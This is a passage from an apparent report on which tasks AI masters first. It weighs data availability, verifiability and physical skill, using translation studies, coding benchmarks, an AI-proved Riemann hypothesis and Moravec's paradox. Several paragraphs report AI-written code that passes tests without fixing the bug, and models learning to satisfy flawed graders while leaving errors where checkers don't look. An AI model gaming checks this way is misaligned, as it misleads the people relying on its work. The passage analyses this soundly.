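Across all 29 languages, the score correlates at 0.86 with the logarithm of the share, and the rank correlation is 0.85. The relationship is about equally strong within the Indo-European family (0.86) and outside it (0.84), so it does not just reflect European languages doing well. Between Fijian and German, which has about 60,000 times as much text, each tenfold increase in text goes with a gain of about 0.12 in the score.

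*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found a similar gap by sending passages through several languages in turn. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 on well-recorded languages and below 50 on poorly recorded ones. Translators generally consider a text faithful if it scores above 80.

Both tests compare translation quality with how much text exists in a language, not with how many translations exist. By the strict definition, the data on this task is pairs of matching texts. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues at Meta (2026) counted those pairs, most of them single sentences, and compared the counts with quality in a Bible-translation test covering 1,560 languages. Quality rose with the number of pairs, with noticeable shifts at about 40,000 pairs, roughly a Bible plus one other source,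 and at 1 million. Some languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs did as well as much better-recorded ones. On inspection, the team suspected that these were close relatives of well-recorded languages, which would be the spillover in Farboodi and colleagues' model. A few languages with more than a million pairs did badly, perhaps because the pairs were poor or covered a narrow range of subjects.

Maltese also shows that counting only web text can be misleading. It has very little web text, but it is an official language of the European Union, which translates its laws into Maltese. Burkert and colleagues suggest that such collections of matched texts explain the high score for Maltese.

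Languages differ in more than data, though. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tried to separate the influences on translation quality, using translations from 7 languages into 52 others. For the translation model NLLB-200, the source language explained 7% of the variation in quality. Adding the amount of web text in the target language raised this to 20%, adding whether the two languages share a script raised it to 33%, and adding relatedness, the variety of word forms and word order raised it to 40%. For a newer model, Tower+, the largest single influence was whether its developers had specifically trained it on the target language.

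The amount of text is therefore only one of several influences, but these figures probably understate the role of data. Web text only roughly approximates what each model trained on, which weakens any measured effect. A shared script or a related language also helps partly because a model can reuse what it learned from other languages' data. Word order is harder to explain this way, and it still had a separate effect in both models.

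Burkert and colleagues note that the major AI companies give the biggest languages dedicated training and testing, so some of the apparent effect of data may come from developers' effort. The gap between the best-recorded and poorly recorded languages is also closing. Between older and newer models, the average score on the ten poorly recorded languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the score on the best-recorded ones rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on the poorly recorded group.

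Translation is strong evidence that data affects how soon AI masters a given task, but much weaker evidence about the order in which AI masters different tasks. Fijian and German sentences are about equally hard to translate for someone who speaks both languages, but payroll and surgery differ in how hard they are to learn from the same number of examples.

Plentiful examples can also teach models the wrong thing. In a separate test, Burkert and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, using sentences that linguists had chosen to trick them. The two best models were right about 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing, though models did far better on ordinary errors. Many of the tricky sentences contained mistakes that native speakers often make, and the researchers think the models accept these mistakes because they are common in the training text. If so, more of the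 same text won't fix the problem, and someone needs to tell the models which sentences are wrong.

### Can developers buy or make the data?

The most serious objection to this predictor is that companies can pay for more examples of a task they want to automate. Farboodi and colleagues describe firms that hire lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to label training data, and they regard the shortage of data as a "cold start" problem that developers will eventually overcome. On this view, scarce data delays a task's automation but doesn't fix its place in the order.

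Employers can also record their staff. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool to log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. The company argued that agents meant to use computers "need real examples of how people actually use them", according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the tool, and Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. In June Meta paused the program after exposing sensitive data to the whole company, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the program as suspended in September. So even a very rich company that controls its employees' computers had trouble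 collecting this kind of data. A hospital or a law firm would also have to protect patients or clients.

Sometimes the main constraint is a shortage of qualified people, not money. Alastruey and colleagues commissioned new translations for very poorly recorded languages and had software generate about 135 million more sentences. They report that their models now understand more than 400 languages sufficiently well, up from about 200. But they also say good translators are hard to find, because in many communities the older people speak the language fluently but not English, while the younger people speak English but are less fluent in the language.

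Data that developers have to make is also a fixed cost, so it pays off only for tasks that people do often enough. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a theory of automation in which training a model for a task costs the same however often the firm uses it. If a set of examples costs $1 million, that comes to ten cents per payroll over ten million payrolls, but $1,000 per repair for an obscure pump that breaks down 1,000 times. When developers make their own data, the order in which tasks are automated depends less on which records already exist and more on which data is worth paying for.

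The translation evidence supports part of the objection. Newer models do much better on languages with little data, so scarce data seems to delay progress rather than prevent it. But those languages still lag as a group, even after deliberate efforts to help them, so the order has largely held so far.

Some systems learn without human examples. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and beat earlier versions that had learned partly from human games. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite this work when they argue that a system with a checkable reward need not stop at the level of the best human workers. AlphaGo Zero is a clear counterexample to the claim that AI needs recorded examples. But a computer can simulate all of Go, and the rules determine who won. A gallbladder operation can't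 be practised a million times through self-play and scored automatically. Self-play replaces the need for data with a need for reliable checking and practice that is easy to repeat, so it is an argument for verifiability as a predictor.

### Ratings of the ten test tasks

These ratings are this reference's own judgments. They are based only on records that ordinary work produces and that developers could plausibly get. They exclude anything companies recorded in order to automate the task, so that past automation efforts don't inflate a rating.

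| Task | Data availability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a payroll | Medium | Software records every run, but employers keep the records private |
| Writing a program that must pass tests | High | Programmers publish huge amounts of code, often with its tests |
| Reading a chest X-ray | High | Hospitals archive films with reports and have released large collections |
| Diagnosing from a case | Medium | Journals print cases with their diagnoses, but most patient records are closed |
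| Removing a gallbladder | Low | Videos show the instruments, not the surgeon's hands |
| Finding the legal authorities on a point | High | Published decisions cite authorities next to the points they support |
| Drafting a brief | Medium | Courts keep filed briefs; the client files behind them are privileged |
| Driving a taxi | Low | An ordinary trip leaves a route and a fare, not what the driver saw and did |
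| Diagnosing a boiler fault from a description | Medium | Owners post symptoms and repairs online, but few threads confirm the fault |
| Wiring a new house | Low | Inspection papers record the result, and nobody records the work |

The rating for driving depends most on the rule. Companies building driverless cars have since recorded many miles of driving, and counting those would make the rating high. Robot developers are now trying to record similar data for manual work.

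The predicted order puts programming, X-rays and legal research first, then payroll, diagnosis, briefs and boiler faults, and finally surgery, driving and wiring. Tasks within each group are tied, so the rank correlation with any untied order of mastery cannot exceed about 0.94. The rank correlation between these ratings and the routineness ratings is exactly 0, so the two sets of forecasts are unrelated on these ten tasks.

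## Verifiability

The argument for verifiability extends the lesson of AlphaGo Zero from games to work. If a computer can easily and reliably judge attempts at a task, a model can practice it, so AI should master it early even if people have left few records of how they do it.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave this idea its best-known form in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He begins by noting that checking an answer can take much less work than producing it, about the same, or much more. A Sudoku takes many trials to solve but a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it takes years.

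Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. "Proportional" is loose here, since he measures neither quantity, but he does break verifiability down into five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
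- Scalable: a computer can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the verdict closely tracks how good the solution really is.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, not just to pass or fail them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1 meets all five conditions. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, has worked on problems like this.

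People can also make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a mathematics competition easy to mark, and a good set of tests saves a programmer from reading code line by line.

Karpathy names three conditions: the task must be resettable, so that a model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. Only the first is missing from Wei's list. Payroll processing is resettable because a program can process the same time sheets repeatedly, whereas removing a patient's gallbladder is not. Where these conditions fail, Karpathy expects progress to be slower and to depend on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from other tasks.

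### Practicing on one problem

Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, once had a bug that made its login function search the database for a user even when nobody had supplied a username. The two-line fix makes the function stop if the username or password is missing. This bug is one of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a test of AI programming that OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes in detail. A developer could use a bug like this for training in the following loop.

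1. The model receives the description of the bug and a copy of the code, but not the tests.
2. It writes, say, eight different repairs. They differ because the model chooses each next word partly at random.
3. A computer applies each repair to a fresh copy of the code and runs two groups of tests. Some tests failed before the repair and should now pass. The others passed before and should still pass.
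4. A repair scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
5. Training adjusts the model's numbers to make the successful repairs more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The tests that passed before the repair catch plausible mistakes. For example, if a repair puts the two new lines slightly too early, before the function has looked for the username under another label, it locks out people on sites where they log in with an email address.

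In its simplest form, the adjustment in step 5 is

$$\Delta w = \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(a_k)$$

*w* is the model's parameters, *K* is the number of attempts, *r* is an attempt's score, *r̄* is the average score, *p(a)* is the probability that the model gives to attempt *a*, and λ sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction to change the parameters to make that attempt more likely. If two of the eight repairs pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Even with a perfect check, then, the model must already succeed some of the time. Wei's continuous reward helps because partial credit lets the model learn from differences between attempts before any of them fully succeeds.

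Training a model to repair code against tests needs no person in the loop, so a developer can run it over thousands of problems and pay only for the computing. The tests don't compare the model's repair with the one a programmer wrote, so a repair that passes gets full marks even if no programmer has thought of it. This is why practice can make the model better than the best programmers. By contrast, a model trained to reproduce radiologists' findings is penalized whenever it disagrees with them, even if it is right.

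*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, in which researchers deleted the key code from 48 published computer science papers and asked AI agents to write a better version. With five hours per task and no internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original authors' code on 28 of them. The experiment didn't measure how much of this skill came from practice and how much from reading other people's code.

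### The RL Feasibility Index

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink turned the argument into a score for every US occupation. They had an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate 17,951 O\*NET tasks by how feasible it would be to build a reinforcement learning setup for each. The model first decides whether the task needs a physical body. If it does, the task scores zero, and 43.9% of the scored tasks fail at this gate. The model rates the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, and the index rescales their average to run from 0 to 100:

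$$RL = \frac{\bar S - 1}{9}\times 100$$

The table works through an invented office task.

| Dimension | High score means | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification method | A program can check the result | 9 |
| Simulability | Software can cheaply imitate the setting | 8 |
| Observability | The needed information exists in digital form | 7 |
| Variability | Cases resemble one another | 7 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 8 |
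| Feedback | Signals come often and in detail | 7 |
| Tool access | Software can use the tools directly | 6 |
| Tangible output | There is a product to grade | 8 |

The mean is 7.5, so the task's score is (7.5 − 1) / 9 × 100 = 72.2. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by each task's importance.

Data entry keyers score highest (76.1), followed by proofreaders (75.5), payroll clerks (75.2) and order clerks (74.3). Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons, and maids and housekeeping cleaners. Among broad groups, computing and mathematical jobs have the highest average (56.1), ahead of office support (53.2), and construction has the lowest (7.6).

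The ranking barely changes when a different model does the rating. Two other models produced occupation scores that correlate with the original ones at 0.97. This agreement does not show that the scores are accurate.

The index also measures more than verifiability. One underlying factor accounts for 69.0% of the variation in the eight dimensions, so tasks that are easy to verify also tend to be easy to simulate and to give frequent feedback. If AI does master high-scoring tasks early, the index won't show which of these properties was responsible.

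The index agrees with older measures mostly on physical work. Across all tasks, it correlates at 0.912 with the exposure score that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Among only the tasks that pass the physical gate, the correlation falls to 0.379. With Eloundou's human ratings in place of the AI ones, the correlation falls from 0.854 across all tasks to −0.102 among those that pass the gate. Both measures score dishwashers low, but they disagree about office and professional work. Physicists, editors and writers score high on exposure and low on the index, because a model can save them time but their output is hard to check.

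Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not tested the index against observed automation, which they list as a next step. The scores also depend on a forecast, because raters were told to assume the availability of any training method that looks achievable within five years. The index therefore states the prediction in detail but is not yet evidence for it.

### Mathematics

Mathematics comes closest to meeting Wei's conditions, because mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and have a computer check every step. In 2026, AI produced results that the best mathematicians had failed to reach. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September, and that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York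 University announced a stronger one on November 20. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers.

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long. Nobody has read it, and nobody needed to, because programs can check it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent program accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in under four. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

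The only thing people still had to check was whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted that statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. The statement is two lines of code, so it takes little work to check, but few professions can specify what they want so briefly.

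This case also helps separate verifiability from data availability. Williams estimates that the proof is longer than all the Lean code people have ever written, so Claude had relatively few human examples of this kind of work. But Claude could learn from a large literature of ordinary mathematics, and it's unclear from the proof how much of its skill came from practice with a proof checker.

Some of the apparent lead of checkable fields may also be a selection effect, because people can recognize success in them sooner. We know within a day that a Lean proof is right. If AI wrote an equally original work of history or legal theory, scholars might argue about it for years, and it would not appear on a list of AI's achievements.

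### Programming

Programmers have long used automatic tests, and AI models' scores on such tests have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it also shows how unreliable the tests can be.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, when the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix with another function name would fail.

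Some of the answers had also appeared in the models' training data. When given part of the one-line description of the Django login bug, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that the programmers had added. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after it audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

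AI-written code can also pass the tests without doing the job. The evaluation organization METR (2026) had four open-source maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems without telling them who had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some had untidy code, but others broke something else or did not fix the bug.

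Maintainers' judgment is noisy as well. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs that the projects had adopted years earlier. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted scores 50%. After the correction, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests. METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on ability, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would get comments and revise.

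FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades solutions against maintainers' criteria for accepting a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task writing these criteria, which cover style, the quality of the new tests, and whether the change stays within scope. A solution that breaks any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and other solutions earn weighted points.

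Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in nearby code that the request did not mention. It reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra at the launch in October.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports results for the same models on three benchmarks, and they show why it would be a mistake to attribute the difference between 80% on SWE-bench and 45% on FrontierCode to the grader.

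| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tests) | Terminal-Bench 4 (tests) | FrontierCode 1.1 (maintainers' criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% | 50.9% |
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% | 44.2% |

Both versions of Terminal-Bench use tests for grading, but the newer one is far harder. One Terminal-Bench 4 task is to rewrite part of a software library so that it gives the same answers at least 5,000 times faster. A program can easily check the result, but a model may still fail the task. SWE-2 and Kimi K3 do better under the maintainers' criteria than on these tests. METR's experiment is better evidence about grading because it kept the tasks the same and changed only the judge.

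The table also provides a small test of the effect of practice. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning on programming, and scores rose by 4.5, 5.8 and 5.8 points on the three benchmarks. So the gains were not limited to benchmarks where tests determine the score. Cognition sells SWE-2 and built FrontierCode, so outside replication would be useful.

### When checking is harder than doing

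The diet example shows that checking work can be far harder than doing it, and computer science has more extreme cases. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop. The intuition that checking is easier than doing comes largely from puzzles like Sudoku, which belong to a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy the solutions are to check.

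A client can refuse work that is hard to check. If nobody can follow a programmer's code, the client can ask for simpler code or a proof that it is correct. A security hole may be hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, and a second AI could do that. This works well for individual faults, but showing that there are none requires looking everywhere, and a model that has learned to satisfy a checker may leave its mistakes where the checker doesn't look.

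The objection reduces the number of tasks that verifier's law covers but doesn't refute the law, which is about tasks that are easy to check. Even among tasks that don't require a body, verification averages 5.2 out of 10 on the RL Feasibility Index, the second-lowest score of the eight dimensions.

Checking is also a cost after training, when a customer has to decide whether to use the result. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), firms hand a task to a machine only if the machine is cheap and a person can check its output affordably. More computing power makes the work cheaper, but checking it takes experts' time, which is scarce.

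When GPT-4o was new, Grant Slatton used this kind of reasoning in *AI follows auditability* to predict that AI would move from fields that are easy to audit to fields that are hard to audit. He expected art to come first, because a buyer can see at once whether a picture looks good, and accounting, law and demanding software such as databases to be among the last. The Berkeley results suggest he was too pessimistic about software, because nobody has to audit code line by line when tests can check it.

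Art also shows that there are two kinds of verifiability, by people and by computers. A buyer can easily judge a picture, but pictures fail Wei's first condition because people don't agree on what a good one is. A computer therefore can't score a picture the way it scores a proof. Image generators still came early, probably because the web holds a huge number of captioned pictures. Automatic checks help a model reach level 1, where it matches professionals in a test. Easy human checks help with level 2, where professionals accept its work without edits. For level 3, where nobody checks each case, users need evidence that the system is reliable overall.

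Even perfect checking leaves some work for people. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), the human effort on a job where a model cannot check itself is roughly

$$H \approx (\nu + c)\,E$$

where *E* is the size of the job, ν is the share of it that calls for new decisions, and *c* is the cost of review. Suppose a job takes ten hours, two tenths of it is new, and review costs three tenths. People then spend about five hours on it. An automatic check removes the review and leaves two hours, because a check tells you whether a result is right and not what you should have wanted. The test task of writing a program that must pass tests avoids this cost, since somebody has already written the tests.

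### Rubrics and AI graders

When a professional task has no answer key, developers can ask experts to break "good" down into a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have another AI model grade each item. The grader can more easily judge whether a legal brief addresses the other side's strongest precedent than whether the brief is persuasive, and it can answer twenty specific questions like this in seconds. The instructions for the RL Feasibility Index treat a subjective task as suitable for training if people can split it into checkable parts.

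Rubrics make more tasks checkable, but they are expensive and imperfect. Experienced programmers spent more than 40 hours writing and refining each of the 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode, or over 6,000 hours in total. Lu and colleagues concede that rubric grading is subjective, and they added adversarial testing and several rounds of review to control the subjectivity. A company would pay for rubrics for work that many customers need, just as it would pay for data that it has to make.

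Errors in a grader also do more harm in training than in an exam, because a model in training learns to repeat whatever earned the mark. OpenAI's reviewers judged that 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. A model trained on those tasks would learn that incomplete repairs are good enough. An AI judge working from a rubric can also pass incomplete work, and its errors are harder to spot than a missing test.

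If rubrics keep improving, a task's verifiability will depend on how much someone is willing to spend on a grader. Verifiability will then be a less useful predictor, just as data availability is less useful when companies pay to record a task.

### Are benchmarks fair evidence?

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also observes that a benchmark that fails his first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. Researchers choose tasks they can grade, so few benchmarks cover tasks that are hard to check. Benchmark results therefore show that AI does well on checkable tasks, but not that it does worse, or improves more slowly, on the others.

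In METR's study, models' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the work than when tests did, as Wei would predict. But the estimate is uncertain, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when only the best models of their time are counted. Translation is evidence against Wei's prediction, because models reached high quality in well-recorded languages even though no simple program can check whether a translation is right.

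Verifiability also doesn't predict the order in which AI will master checkable tasks. Tests grade both versions of Terminal-Bench, but models score about 90% on one and between 20% and 58% on the other. The law allows for this by covering only tasks that are "possible to solve", but predicting which of those AI will solve first also requires a measure of difficulty.

### Ratings of the ten test tasks

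These ratings are this report's own judgments. They cover only how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can judge a result using the checks that ordinary work provides, without special rubrics. They don't depend on whether a machine could practice the task in software. Wiring a house would score zero on the RL Feasibility Index because it is physical, but this report treats physical skill as a separate predictor.

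| Task | Verifiability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a payroll | High | Software can recalculate pay from the contract and tax tables |
| Writing a program that must pass tests | High | The tests give a verdict in seconds or minutes |
| Reading a chest X-ray | Medium | A CT scan or later films settle some findings; radiologists dispute others |
| Diagnosing from a case | Medium | Later tests often confirm the disease, but not always or soon |
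| Removing a gallbladder | Low | Complications can appear days later, and outcomes depend on the patient |
| Finding the legal authorities on a point | Medium | It is easy to look up a cited case, but hard to show that none is missing |
| Drafting a brief | Low | Lawyers disagree about arguments, and a ruling comes months later |
| Driving a taxi | Medium | A bad trip is obvious, but serious crashes are too rare to show up in a few trips |
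| Diagnosing a boiler fault from a description | Medium | The repair confirms it, but only after a visit |
| Wiring a new house | High | A meter and an inspection catch most faults quickly |

Driving is the hardest task to rate for verifiability. A single trip is easy to judge, which would support a high rating, but a passenger also needs to know that the driver will not make a fatal mistake once in many thousands of trips.

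The predicted order puts payroll, programming and wiring first, then X-rays, diagnosis, legal research, driving and boiler faults, and surgery and briefs last. Because of these ties, its rank correlation with any untied order of mastery cannot exceed about 0.92. The verifiability ratings have a correlation of 0.51 with the routineness ratings, since written rules often also provide a way to check the work, but only 0.17 with the data availability ratings. The verifiability and data ratings differ most for wiring, which ties for first place on verifiability and last place on data.

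## Sensorimotor demand and Moravec's paradox

Wiring a house ties for first on verifiability, yet few people expect AI to do it soon, because it is manual work. The sensorimotor demand predictor covers this. It implies that AI will first master the tasks that need the least perception, movement and dexterity. The demand varies between jobs. A taxi driver needs sharp eyes and quick reactions but moves only a wheel and two pedals, while a surgeon makes hundreds of different hand movements in one operation.

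### Moravec's claim

The best-known statement of the idea is in the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, but very hard, perhaps impossible, to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and get around. This seems paradoxical because we judge how hard something is by how much effort it takes us.

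Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. The parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving are the product of about a billion years of evolution, so they work extremely well and we hardly notice them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are still bad at it. Algebra feels hard because our brains are poorly suited to it, but a machine designed to do it may be simple.

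Ten years later Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, turned this into an explicit order. He described a landscape of human abilities that rising computer power slowly floods, with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had reached the foothills by then, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

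He also estimated how far it had to rise. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying these gives

$$100 \times 10^{6} \times 10 \times 10^{5} = 10^{14}\ \text{instructions per second}$$

and he expected home computers to reach this before 2030.

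Moravec published this order before most of the outcomes, so he wasn't rating the tasks in hindsight. He was right about both ends, since machines took over arithmetic first and still struggle with hand-eye coordination in ordinary homes. The middle of his order fits less well. He ranked social interaction as far harder than theorem proving, and a program did settle a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra in 1996. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported, by Alpöge and Claude, came only in November 2026, years after language models could hold a fluent conversation.

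### Erdil's argument

A skill's evolutionary age alone can't explain whether it is hard for machines. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil (2024) makes this objection in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* and reformulates the argument so that it correctly identifies the hard skills.

Erdil starts with the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which he puts at 400 megabytes, though at two bits per letter it would be nearer 750. Either way, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list the connections. So evolution can only have shaped the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. In machine-learning terms, a human life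 is a training run that uses a method produced by evolution.

The next step is to estimate how much computation that training run uses. Each connection fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and Erdil counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation. That gives 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, and the low end matches the figure Moravec had reached from the retina. A person lives about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so

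$$\left(10^{14}\ \text{to}\ 10^{16}\right) \times 10^{9} = 10^{23}\ \text{to}\ 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

Erdil then compares this with AI, arguing that computation, data and algorithms account for any difference in performance between two learning systems. The leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation as a brain, and much more data than anyone takes in over a lifetime. If their algorithms were as good as the brain's, they would beat people at everything. They don't, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. Its algorithms aren't better for every task, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them fairly accurately.

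Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be best at tasks where natural selection has had a long time to work and where doing better greatly improved an animal's chances of leaving descendants. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Selection is slow, and even bacteria under antibiotics, which need resistance to survive, can take hundreds of generations to become mostly resistant. Abstract reasoning was very useful, but selection has not had long enough to work on it. Selection had enough time to improve communication, but being good at it helps little in a species where everyone else is bad at it.

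The less evolution has optimized people for a task, and the more AI's training data exceeds what a person can see in a lifetime, the earlier Erdil expects AI to automate it. He used these two criteria to draw up a list in December 2024.

| Expected early | Expected late |
|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research | Car mechanics |
| Software engineering | Plumbers |
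| Novels, music and digital art | Surgeons |
| Parts of senior management that people can do remotely | |

He expected AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them, since there are social and legal reasons to keep a person in the post. He also distinguished physical skill from physical presence. Teachers and pharmacists mostly work in person, but they don't need complex perception or dexterity, so he did not group them with plumbers.

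AI has since advanced in mathematics and programming at least as fast as Erdil's list suggests. But the tasks early on that list are also rich in data, easy to check, or both, so AI's progress on them can't show that evolution played a role.

### The variance rule

Nobody can look up how strongly evolution has selected for skill at bookkeeping or plumbing, so Erdil proposes using the variation in people's ability as a proxy. Where selection has been strong for a long time, people end up nearly equal. Nobody is born with a metabolism ten times as efficient as the next person's, but one mathematician may well produce ten times as much research as another. His working rule is that the wider the gap on a task between the median person and the best people at equal training time, the earlier AI will automate it. Without the training-time condition, the gap would partly measure who had practiced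 more. Erdil says the rule does not always work well and offers it as one signal among many.

The rule also explains why we misjudge which tasks are hard. We call a task hard when the best people are much better at it than we are, so chess seems harder than talking, and talking seems harder than controlling our muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse.

A reader of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that physical performance also varies enormously, since hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player however much they trained. Another replied that evolution selected for abilities like walking and running, not gymnastics. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk it in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. An ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as much thinking time as the world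 champion would still lose.

This is a fair defense of the theory, but it makes the rule hard to apply to jobs, since evolution didn't select for installing cable either. The size of the gap also depends on the unit. We can measure runners' times in hours, but there is no natural way to say whether being 4.5 times slower is a bigger gap than never winning a game.

A more serious problem is that people can perform equally well for a reason unrelated to evolution, because nearly everyone who learns a simple enough task does it almost perfectly. Clerks who copy forms into a spreadsheet differ little in accuracy, so the rule would predict that their work is automated late, but computers took over this kind of work first. The rule can be useful only for tasks hard enough that a person could do them badly.

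### Has anyone tested it?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputes nearly all of this in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026). He mainly objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the two against each other. He thinks people see a pattern only because they leave out half the tasks.

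| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; spotting hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers every day solve tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, but researchers rarely write papers about them. Tasks that are hard for both attract little serious work because there is no progress to report. AI researchers care more about tasks that are easy for only one of the two, such as soccer, which is easier for humans and so known to be possible, and web search, which is easier for machines and makes money. If we look only at these tasks, human and machine difficulty seem to be opposites.

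This effect could be strong. Suppose each of the four cells holds 100 tasks. The correlation between being easy for people and being easy for AI is then 0. Without the two boring cells, the correlation among the remaining 200 tasks is exactly −1.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec was thinking of 1970s programs that worked out how to stack blocks, which did well only in closed worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about law or science needs common sense, which proponents of the paradox list among the things that are hard for AI. There may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it. He suggests that AI lags in legal reasoning because it can't write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on them, which is the same as the argument for verifiability.

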